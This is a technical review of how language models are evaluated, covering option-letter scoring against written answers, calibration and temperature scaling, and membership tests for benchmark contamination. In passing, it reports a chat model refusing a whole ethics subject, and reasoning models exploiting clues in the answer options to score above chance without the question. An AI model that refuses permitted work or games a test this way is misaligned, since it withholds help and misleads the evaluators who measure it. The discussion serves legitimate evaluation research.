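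On the same benchmark, Llama 2 7B Chat's most probable letter matched its written answer 81% of the time in this study by Lyu and colleagues, and 49% of the time in *My Answer is C* by Wang and colleagues. The two teams graded the written answers differently, but the difference in prompts probably matters more. Lyu and colleagues ended their prompt with "The correct answer is", so a letter fits next. Wang and colleagues scored the start of the reply, where Llama 2 often writes "Sure" or declines to answer.

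Cappelletti and colleagues tested this idea directly by writing the opening of the reply for the model, a technique called prefilling. After the marker that opens the assistant's turn, they inserted "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and scored the letters at the next position. They compared this with ordinary letter scoring and with an instruction in the prompt. On MMLU, the accuracies in percent included:

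| Model | Letter scoring | With an instruction | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 | 63.7 | 68.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 65.1 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 76.4 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 68.9 | 68.3 | 69.1 |

Gemma's accuracy more than doubled with no change to its weights, so its original score mostly reflected how it opens a reply. The instruction alone raised Gemma's accuracy nearly as much but lowered Mistral-Nemo's by 7 points. Across 14 benchmarks, prefilling raised the eight models' average accuracy by between 1.8 and 25.9 points, though it did not help on every one. Cappelletti and colleagues report that prefilling often matches generative evaluation with much less computation.

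Prefilling fixes letter scoring by changing what it measures to the answer a model gives when it has to name an option immediately. This prevents the model from refusing, asking for more information or working through the problem first, even if it would otherwise have done so.

### Why scoring and sampling must sometimes disagree

Scoring a model's option probabilities and reading the answer it writes can give different results, even when the probabilities fall on the right tokens. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using tests of whether models refer to people by the correct pronoun. The paper does not describe its six models as chat-tuned, so its results show how the two methods diverge in general, not what tuning does.

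Researchers converted three existing datasets so that each could support both a probability test and a generation test of a model's pronoun choice. For the probability test, they filled a gap in a sentence with each pronoun and took the one that gave the sentence the lowest perplexity. For the generation test, they let the model continue a text and took the first pronoun it wrote. The verdicts from the two tests differed in 20.2% of cases, and in 24.2% when the person's pronoun was *xe*, a newer alternative to *he* and *she*.

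Much of an agreement rate of about 80% can be due to chance. Two unrelated methods that each find the correct pronoun 90% of the time agree in 82% of cases. On two datasets built from sentences written for the test, the correlation between the two methods' verdicts was mostly close to zero. On the third, where the scored sentences came from the models' own continuations, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Likelihoods better predicted what a model would write when the scored text resembled its own writing.

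Subramonian and colleagues derive the chance of disagreement when the next word is a pronoun. If *p\** is the pronoun that scoring selects, and the model samples its word from the context *c*, then

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{P(p^* \mid c)}{\sum_p P(p \mid c)}$$

The sum covers all pronouns that fit the gap. δ is lowest when *p\** is also the most probable next word, and even then it is zero only if the other pronouns have no probability. If the pronouns' shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, scoring always selects the first one, but sampling produces a different one 40% of the time.

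Scoring and sampling disagree even more often if the words after the gap change which option scores highest. Suppose the shares are 0.5 for *they*, 0.3 for *xe* and 0.2 for the other pronouns, but the rest of the sentence is twice as probable after *xe* as after any other pronoun. Scoring the whole sentence then selects *xe*, since 0.3 × 2 is more than 0.5, but a sampled continuation uses another pronoun 70% of the time because the model generates the pronoun before the words that follow it.

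The derivation assumes that every word is one token and that the program samples from the full distribution. It also counts a switch between two wrong pronouns as a disagreement, although a grader would mark both wrong. But the same reasoning applies to exam letters. In the "Sure" example, C had 40% of the letters' probability, so a model forced to sample a letter would name another one 60% of the time. Greedy decoding removes this source of disagreement, and Wang and colleagues used it for their main results, so the mismatches they found came from how the replies began and developed, not from random sampling.

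### Errors in grading written answers

Generative evaluation avoids the problem of where to look for an answer, but evaluators must then work out which option each reply gives. Wang and colleagues identified the chosen option correctly only 55% of the time when they searched the survey replies for fixed patterns, and 99% of the time with a classifier they trained on 1,000 labelled replies. A classifier trained on today's models may still misclassify replies from a model with a different style.

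The same difficulty affects models that write out long reasoning. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) applied five extraction rules to the output of five such models. One rule required a precise phrase such as "Answer: X", another accepted any option letter near the end, and a third used a labelled field where the model was told to put its choice. The benchmark scores depended significantly on the rule.

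Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* that language models used to extract answers from other models' responses also make systematic errors. They report that strict format instructions make answers easier to extract, but that models reason better when they answer in free-form text. A low score under a strict format can therefore mean that the instructions made the model reason worse.

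Simple rules also fail in tests other than exams. Subramonian and colleagues checked 2,400 of their models' texts by hand and found that the first pronoun sometimes referred to another person and the error came later. Some texts repeated the person's name and used no pronoun, and the automatic rule counted these as correct. They also sampled five texts per prompt, and the verdict often varied between them, so a single sampled answer adds noise that a likelihood score does not have.

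### Knowledge and behaviour

Refusals show most clearly that the two methods measure different things. One MMLU subject describes two short scenarios and asks whether the main character does something clearly wrong in each. Wang and colleagues report that Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in this subject, so it failed the whole subject when graded on its written answers. Letter scoring still produced a score, because one letter always has the highest probability. *HEAD-QA v2* notes that its likelihood test also leaves no question unanswered, by design.

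Complete failure is the accurate result for someone deciding whether to use Llama2-7b-Chat to discuss ethics. The refusals don't show whether the model can tell right from wrong in these scenarios. The letter score might, but only if it is well above the 25% expected from guessing. If each subject counts equally, scoring at chance instead of zero on one of 57 subjects raises the average by about 0.4 points, so an overall score would barely reflect the model's refusal to answer questions on that subject.

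Option scoring can miss knowledge that shows up in a model's written answers, so using the first to measure knowledge and the second to measure behaviour is too simple. Gemma-7b-Instruct wrote correct answers to half the MMLU questions while its first-token score was close to chance. An evaluator who relied on the first-token score would have concluded that the model knew very little. Accuracy well above chance by any method suggests that the model has relevant information, provided the options do not give the answers away, but failure by one method may only mean that the method did not detect the information.

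Subramonian and colleagues recommend matching the evaluation to the intended use, so an application that ranks existing sentences should be tested with probabilities and a chatbot with generated text. Testing a chatbot's behaviour therefore means using the same template, system instructions and sampling settings that users will get. Direct scoring is still better for some questions about knowledge, such as whether a model can tell which of two nearly identical sentences is grammatical.

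### Models that reason before answering

Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Scoring the option letters right after the question measures what such a model predicts before it has done that work.

Li and colleagues studied an especially awkward version, in which the prompt asks for reasoning but the evaluator doesn't wait for it. They added "Let me think step by step." to the prompt and scored the answer letters at the very next position. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all 4,241 questions in the ScienceQA test set were:

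| How the answer was taken | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Letter scoring, no request for reasoning | 80.76% |
| Letter scoring straight after the request | 45.48% |
| Written reasoning, then the answer | 75.24% |
| Linear probe at the position after the request | 78.94% |

When the contents of the options were shuffled, letter scoring after the request picked the first option 93.54% of the time. In one case, the model gave the correct answer, C, a probability of 0.904 without the request, but with the request it gave A a probability of 0.980. The model still reached C in its written reasoning. The probe's success suggests that the information was present but the letter probabilities no longer reflected it, much as Laubrock found with judgments about German texts.

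Written reasoning did slightly worse than plain letter scoring, but Li and colleagues counted 215 replies as wrong because the software could not extract an answer from them. Accuracy among the remaining replies was about 79%. Reasoning therefore brought no clear benefit on these questions, and extraction errors explain most of the gap.

Rescaling the letters' probabilities to add up to 1 does not fix the score, because the request to reason also changed their ranking. The effect depends on the prompt's wording, the test and the model. Ending the prompt with just "Reasoning:" lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. Accuracy for the same model fell from 82% to 28% on questions about diagrams but rose from 93% to 99% on MMBench, another image benchmark. A different model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, lost only 3 points on ScienceQA. The experiment used ordinary chat-tuned models asked to reason, so it does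 not show how large the effect is in models that RLVR has trained to reason at length.

Option scoring can include the model's reasoning. *STEP* (2026) lets the model write its reasoning first, then scores the option letters after each step. This takes one extra pass per step, without generating more text.

Letting a model reason over visible options creates another problem, because the options contain clues. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), models answered two versions of the same problems. One version listed the options, and the other hid them and required the model to write a program that computed the answer. Accuracy was higher with the options listed, even after a correction for guessing. In some cases, a model reached the same wrong number in both versions, then chose the nearest option when options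 were listed.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) measured how well models score when they see the options but not the question. Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above chance, and even the weakest reasoning model did better than the best model without reasoning. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning and found that models also recalled facts, spotted false options and guessed the missing question before answering it. These skills overlap with what an exam is meant to test, but they still make the score a poor estimate of what a model can do without the options.

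*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) removes the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches a reference. The paper reports that this method agrees with human grading much better than multiple choice does. The method depends on the second model, and it works only where a short reference answer can settle whether a reply is right.

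### What evaluators do now

Log-likelihood scoring is more common in evaluations of pretraining, where models can't yet follow a question-and-answer format. Lambert describes exact match between a written answer and the correct one as the standard after post-training. Each method suits the models it is meant for, but the difference between a base model's option score and its chat version's written score combines the effect of tuning with the effect of changing the test.

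The scoring method also depends on how much access researchers have to a model. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, could partly obtain option probabilities for GPT-4o, because OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens. It could not get them for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models it tested. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* ranks likelihoods for models with public weights and grades written answers for closed ones. This is practical, but it compares models using two kinds of score. The 20-point gap between Gemma's scores in *Look at the Text* shows how much a model's position could depend on which kind it received.

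*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of regional knowledge, scores every model on its written answers. It lets the 19 chat-tuned models with public weights reason freely and asks them to put a letter inside an answer tag. Its stated reasons are that several commercial models do not provide log-probabilities and that tokenisation and length normalisation can bias likelihood scores. The paper acknowledges that this method may confuse regional knowledge with the ability to follow instructions, but treats that ability as a minimum requirement for a modern model. That assumption is reasonable for ranking assistants but weaker for measuring what tuning did to a model's knowledge, since the base model may know the answer but fail the format. To measure the effect of tuning, an evaluator would need to score both the base and tuned models by written answers and by option probabilities, then report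 how often the two methods give the same answer, question by question.

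## Token probability as a measure of confidence

Evaluators use the size of an option's probability as well as its rank. In the earlier example of a reply that usually begins with "Sure", C had 40% of the probability shared among the four letters. Calling this 40% confidence assumes that answers with that score are right about 40% of the time. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right at every level of confidence. Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that gives every answer a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though 30% of its answers are wrong.

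### Measuring calibration error

Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so evaluators group them into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*N* is the total number of answers and |*B_m*| the number in bin *m*. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

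| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.080 |

The ECE is 0.135. Accuracy is below confidence in every bin, so the model is overconfident.

A low ECE does not make a model's confidence useful. The model in the table is right 68% of the time, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.68, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use those confidences to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) recommends knowing the limits of each measure and describes two alternatives. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer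 and 0 for a wrong one. It is about 0.222 for the model in the table, 0.218 for the constant 0.68, and 0.202 for a model that gives the three groups confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. This last model has the lowest score because it is both calibrated and informative. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. It measures only the ranking, so it would stay the same if a model inflated all its confidences without changing their order.

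ECE also depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins. Of the studies discussed below, one uses ten bins of equal width, another uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and a third replaces the bins with a smooth curve. Their calibration errors are therefore best compared within a study.

### Why log loss favours honest probabilities

Log loss is lowest when a model assigns the true probabilities, as in the tea and coffee example. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to one of two possible answers on each question in a set, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce its loss without adding any knowledge about the questions.

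In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a theorem. They consider adjustments that raise or lower the probability of a model's top answer by an amount that depends only on the model's current confidence in that answer. A model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers if and only if no such adjustment would lower its log loss. The theorem does not establish that training finds these adjustments, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves few easy improvements unused. Earlier theory only partly supports this assumption.

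A reward for correct answers has a different optimum. Suppose the same questions earn a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives its preferred answer with probability *p*, its expected reward is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.2*p*. This is highest at *p* = 1, where the model puts all its probability on the preferred answer but is still right only 60% of the time. A KL penalty keeps the optimum below 1. If the reference policy has the calibrated probability of 0.6 and β is 0.1, the formula for the tuned distribution gives 0.92. The calculation assumes that the model has no information about which questions its preferred answer is wrong on.

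### The early evidence and the temperature repair

The best-known early comparison is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plots the model's calibration before and after post-training. The base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model was less so. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report for the finding that tuning can hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

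A year earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reported a similar contrast in Anthropic's models. The base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions by letter. The largest was well calibrated across BIG-Bench, a broad collection of tasks, and even on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but it depended on letting the model compare concrete options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, because the models chose that option too rarely.

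The same researchers' RLHF models at first looked badly miscalibrated. In what they call a quick experiment, a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three different evaluations.

With two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a probability of 0.90 to 0.71, 0.99 to 0.86, and 0.999 to 0.94. Rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it cannot make confident answers right more often than hesitant ones. That relation must already hold for a temperature to bring confidence into line with accuracy across the range. The success of rescaling therefore implies that RLHF preserved the ranking of answers but distorted the scale of their probabilities. Someone who uses the probabilities only to decide which answers to check first may not need to correct them, but someone who acts on every answer above 0.9 needs to.

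The experiment used one kind of RLHF, and the paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

### Which stage does the damage

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attribute miscalibration to supervised tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model, on two sets of instructions with answers: Alpaca, generated by an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant, written by volunteers. They measured ECE on ordinary next-token prediction, on the first token of names in Wikipedia text, and on MMLU.

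Supervised tuning generally worsened calibration on all three tests, and each pass through the data worsened it further. Tuning on Alpaca did more damage than tuning on the volunteers' answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because Alpaca's answers are more alike, and they checked by comparing how much each set varies in meaning. On MMLU, the first pass through the volunteers' answers improved calibration, but further passes worsened it. Three rounds of RLHF on top of the Alpaca model did not make calibration significantly worse.

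The RLHF result from Zhu and colleagues is weaker than it looks. To save compute, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Their supervised experiments showed that LoRA protects calibration, so the RLHF run had a safeguard that the most damaging supervised runs lacked. The run also started from a model that was already poorly calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues predict that SFT preserves calibration because it uses log loss, while DPO, RLHF and RLVR may not. To test this on open questions, they used a measure of confidence that treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. They drew 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They call a model semantically calibrated when this confidence matches its accuracy.

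More than 650 evaluations of semantic calibration covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of questions, two in mathematics and two on facts. When base models answered directly, nearly all were well calibrated, including those with less than a billion parameters. Semantic calibration did not improve as models became more capable, whereas the calibration of letter probabilities in Anthropic's study did. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

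The most direct test compared the base model Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated, as the theory predicts.

The two studies' results may be compatible even though their conclusions conflict. Training on log loss encourages calibrated probabilities on new text only while the loss on that text is still falling. Zhu and colleagues made three passes through a small dataset, and the steady worsening of calibration suggests that their models were overfitting. Nakkiran and colleagues describe the same process in image classifiers, which become overconfident when training continues after the test loss has started to rise. SFT could therefore harm calibration in a long run on uniform data but not in a short run on varied data, and preference tuning could be a separate source of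 overconfidence. Confirming this would require one experiment that varied both SFT and preference tuning and used the same measure of confidence for each, since Zhu and colleagues scored single tokens and Nakkiran and colleagues scored meanings.

### When the model reasons first

The style of the reply matters as well as the training. Nakkiran and colleagues asked for a short answer, a full sentence or written reasoning followed by an answer. Their smoothed calibration errors for three Qwen3 models, mostly on competition mathematics, were:

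| Model | Base, short | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, short | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

A calibration error of 0.94 means that a model is almost certain of answers that are almost always wrong. The column is hard to interpret, though, because some Qwen models reasoned even when told to give only the answer. The researchers discarded replies to that prompt longer than about 15 characters, so the figures cover only the rest. Hard questions also allow larger errors, because an overconfident model's error can't exceed its share of wrong answers.

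The base models' results are more surprising. These models had no preference tuning, yet reasoning made them underconfident and raised their calibration error about tenfold. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 solutions reach the same number and the other 20 reach various other numbers. The model's confidence in the most common number is 0.6, but on questions like this that number is right nearly every time.

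The theory explains this by the order in which a model writes. To make its final answer less probable, a model has to change the probabilities of its first tokens, which it can do only if it can already predict that answer. It can do so when asked for the capital of France, but usually not when asked for a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small LoRA additions to five Qwen2.5 base models. Each addition had to predict, immediately after a grade-school mathematics question, the range of final answers that the original model would reach. The more accurately it did this, the better calibrated the original model was. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it could reveal poor calibration on ungraded questions.

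Measuring how often a model reaches an answer requires sampling many solutions, because the probability of the answer token after the reasoning depends on the solution already written. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions lead to 12, and each solution ends by giving its own result a probability of 0.99. The token "12" then scores 0.99 in every solution that leads to it. That score is the probability of the answer given the preceding reasoning, and it would be just as high after a mistaken calculation.

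### Why one temperature may not be enough

Tuned models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the competition problems. Fixing the underconfidence requires sharper probabilities and fixing the overconfidence requires flatter ones, so no single correction can fix both.

Even when a model is overconfident on two tests, a single temperature may not correct it on both. Suppose each test has two options per question, and the model's confidence is 99% on both, but it is right 86% of the time on the first and 95% on the second. Matching its confidence to its accuracy takes a temperature of 2.5 on the first test and about 1.6 on the second. Using 2.5 for both would lower its confidence on the second test to about 86%, 9 points below its accuracy.

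The required correction also varies within a single reply. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, note that the tokens that carry an answer or a fact make up a small part of most text, so a temperature fitted to every token mostly reflects the other tokens. Their method adds one network layer that uses the model's internal state to set a separate temperature at each position. The temperature applies equally to all candidate tokens at that position, so it does not change their ranking or the model's accuracy. The layer learns to sharpen the prediction when the model's top token is correct and to flatten it towards a uniform distribution when that token is wrong.

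Xie and colleagues fitted both the single temperature and the adaptive layer to GPT-4's answers to general instructions, then measured ECE on three other tests:

| Model | Test | No scaling | One temperature | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
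| | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

The single temperature removed less than a tenth of the 7B Llama model's error on MMLU, a much poorer result than Anthropic's repair produced. Xie and colleagues fitted that temperature to different text, so the table doesn't rule out that another single value would have worked on MMLU. It does show that a temperature fitted to general replies may transfer poorly to exam questions.

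Of all the methods compared, the adaptive method had the lowest ECE in eight of the nine rows. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where a method with a separate scale for each vocabulary item did marginally better. A lower ECE did not always come with a better Brier score. For the 13B Llama model on TriviaQA, the adaptive method's Brier score was 0.200, the same as with no scaling, while the single temperature reached 0.185 (lower is better). The adaptive method had matched average confidence to accuracy without making the individual confidences more informative. For the two tests with written answers, confidence was the average probability of all the reply's tokens, so it also reflected the words around the answer.

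*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can also give very different distributions of answers to two phrasings of the same question. If it gives an answer a probability of 0.9 under one phrasing and 0.5 under another, adjusting the temperature cannot separate the effect of the question from the effect of the wording. Cox and colleagues sampled one answer to each of six paraphrases, rather than six answers to a single phrasing. They report that this made uncertainty a better guide to correctness without lowering accuracy. They call the improvement calibration but measure it by AUROC, which tests how well uncertainty ranks answers, not whether the confidence values match the model's actual accuracy.

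In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a fitted temperature is tied to its dataset and that a given set of weights may have no universal value. Their method, CALM, changes the model rather than its outputs. It fine-tunes the model to predict correct answers while adjusting the training loss to keep the entropy of its predictions high. They report good calibration on multiple-choice and open questions, with the clearest advantage on kinds of data not used for fitting. They chose four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that were known to be poorly calibrated after preference tuning. Raising entropy suits such models, but it would worsen the calibration of an underconfident model. Nakkiran and colleagues found underconfidence in both base and tuned models that reasoned before answering.

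Outsiders can say little about how well calibrated the leading models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They present this as an illustration rather than a full survey.

### Confidence stated in words

A model can also write "I am 80% sure", but the probability it assigns to the token "80" is a different quantity from the 80% it states. Evaluators can separately test whether answers that come with this sentence are right 80% of the time, using the same bins and the same ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count behaviour, such as hedging or declining to answer, as a third signal of confidence.

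According to the studies that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense review, the stated confidence of chat-tuned models is sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities, but a model's token probabilities can also be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not. Stated confidence is what most users see, and evaluators can obtain it from closed models. But it changes with the phrasing of the request, and if it is poorly calibrated, the model may either lack a usable estimate of its own accuracy or express a good estimate badly.

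*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tests whether a model can judge its own answers. The model first proposes an answer. The evaluator then shows it the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "True". This token probability refers to whether the answer is correct, so it does not shrink when the answer has many possible wordings. Without examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. With 20 examples, they were reasonably calibrated, and the 52-billion-parameter model's answers were far more often right when the probability of "True" was above 50%.

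Those were base models. A chat-tuned model's measured confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have proposed it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that such models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from the user. An evaluator can therefore change the measured confidence just by moving the proposed answer from the assistant's turn to the user's turn.

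## Testing whether a tuned model has seen a text

When a text scores unusually well, an evaluator may conclude that the model saw it in training. A membership test applies this inference systematically by scoring each text and labeling the high scorers as members, meaning texts from the training data. Privacy researchers use such tests to look for personal information, and evaluators use them to look for contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in training data.

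Likelihood-based tests assume that training on a text raises its probability more than it raises the probability of similar unseen texts. This assumption has some basis for pretraining and SFT, which both raise the probability of the training text. RLHF and RLVR instead reward answers the model wrote itself, which may look nothing like the text the evaluator wants to check. Detection therefore depends on when the model saw the text and what training followed.

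### How membership scores work

The simplest score, usually called Loss, is the average log-probability of a text's tokens, written φ(*y* | *x*) below. It is the average log loss with the sign reversed, so a seen text should score closer to zero. Min-K% averages only the least probable tokens, typically the bottom 20%, on the theory that an unseen text will contain a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. Suppose one ten-token text has eight tokens with a log-probability of −0.5 and two with −4, while another has −1.2 for every token. Both have a Loss score of −1.2, but their Min-K% scores are −4 and −1.2, so only Min-K% rates the second text as more likely to have been seen.

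Both scores can mistake an easy text for a seen one. The days of the week in order are probable under any model. Reference-based scores correct for this with a second model that has not seen the text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, use a version of a score called LiRA that divides one average by the other:

$$\mathrm{LiRA} = \frac{\phi_{\mathrm{tested}}(y \mid x)}{\phi_{\mathrm{reference}}(y \mid x)}$$

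Suppose the tested model was trained on an obscure text but not on an easy one. The easy text has an average loss of 1.0 nats in both the tested model and a reference model, while the obscure text has 2.0 in the tested model and 2.5 in the reference. Judged by the tested model's loss alone, the easy text looks more likely to have been in the training data. Dividing the tested model's loss by the reference model's gives 1.0 for the easy text and 0.8 for the obscure one, and the lower ratio correctly points to the obscure text. This method needs a reference model that was trained similarly but without the text in question, which an outsider may not have.

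Researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that a test ranks a random member (a text the model was trained on) above a random non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but an evaluator who accuses a developer of training on a benchmark needs a threshold with very few false alarms. Some studies therefore also report the share of members a test finds at a fixed false-alarm rate.

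### Text seen in pretraining

These tests work poorly on pretraining data even before chat tuning. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that most barely beat guessing on base models whose training data is public. A base model typically sees each document only once or a few times among billions, and many unseen documents share long passages with seen ones. A poor result on a chat-tuned model is therefore not evidence that tuning removed a signal.

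Few studies have run the same membership test on the same pretraining texts with both a base model and its chat version. In principle, the rise in perplexity after tuning could leave the test's ranking of texts unchanged or make it even less accurate. Suppose members have an average loss of 2.9 nats per token and non-members 3.0, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives an AUROC of about 0.56. If tuning adds 0.3 nats to every text, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, although a threshold set on the base model would miss many members it used to catch. If tuning instead changes each text's loss by a different amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and no relation to membership, AUROC drops to about 0.54.

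The perplexity measurements by Li and colleagues don't settle which case is more common, because they are averages for whole collections.

Using the base model as the reference for its own chat version would not solve the problem. Both models saw the pretraining text, so dividing one loss by the other would remove most of the effect the evaluator is looking for.

A model's internal states may contain some information about its pretraining. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained linear probes on the internal states of Qwen2-7B to separate texts from before and after a cutoff date. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.78, well above a classifier that used only word statistics. But the internal states may also encode clues about a text's period that word statistics miss, so the probe could be detecting when a text was written rather than whether the model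 was trained on it.

### Text seen in SFT, before reinforcement learning

SFT suits membership tests better because the datasets are smaller and developers often train on them several times. The model from before SFT is also a natural reference, since it was not trained on the new data. EZ-MIA focuses on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly, and checks whether the correct token's probability is still higher than in the pretrained model. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small older model, it found 14.0% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is far more than the 1.8% found by earlier work but still a small minority.

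Developers of reasoning models often follow SFT with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues tested whether contamination during SFT remains detectable afterwards. They started from two chat-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and randomly split each of six mathematics and science benchmarks into members and non-members. Another model, QwQ-32B, wrote a reasoned solution to each member question. For the Qwen model, they mixed three copies of each solution into 10,000 other training examples and made five passes over the mixture, so the model saw every solution 15 times.

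They then trained the contaminated models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. In the main runs, its questions came from a separate mathematics dataset that Wang and colleagues had screened for overlap with the benchmarks. The table gives the average AUROC over the six benchmarks:

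| Model and score | After SFT | After 64 GRPO steps | After 156 GRPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Loss | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Loss | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Min-K% | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiRA | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Results on individual benchmarks were less consistent than these averages. The two AIME mathematics contests have only 15 members and 15 non-members each, and on AIME 2024 the Qwen model's LiRA score rose from 0.82 to 0.88 after 64 steps. Several other methods performed close to chance before GRPO began. One checked whether the model could complete a question from its opening, and another whether its answers to the same question were nearly identical.

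The benchmark scores stayed inflated even though the Loss score could barely detect the contamination. Before GRPO, the contaminated Qwen model answered 47.2% of questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for a clean model that had the same SFT without the benchmark solutions. After 64 steps of GRPO, the contaminated model scored 45.6%. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, relative to the clean model before GRPO. The inflation is 5.0 points relative to a clean model that also had GRPO, which scored 40.5%.

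Extra training alone did not weaken the signal. When Wang and colleagues continued SFT on clean data for four more passes, the tests still detected the contamination.

Developers rarely publish the reasoning they use in SFT, so for the table Wang and colleagues scored eight responses that each model wrote to each question, rather than the texts it had trained on. Like any model's perplexity on its own output, these scores measure how narrow the model's distribution is. The method assumes that a model is more certain when it answers a question it has seen. The fall in AUROC shows that this difference in certainty shrank. It doesn't show whether the probability of the QwQ-32B solutions returned to normal, so a developer or auditor who had those solutions might still find a signal.

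Scoring the questions is not a substitute for scoring the solutions. On the contaminated Qwen model before GRPO, the Loss score for question tokens had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, probably because the SFT loss in this experiment covered only the solutions.

### Why GRPO narrows the gap

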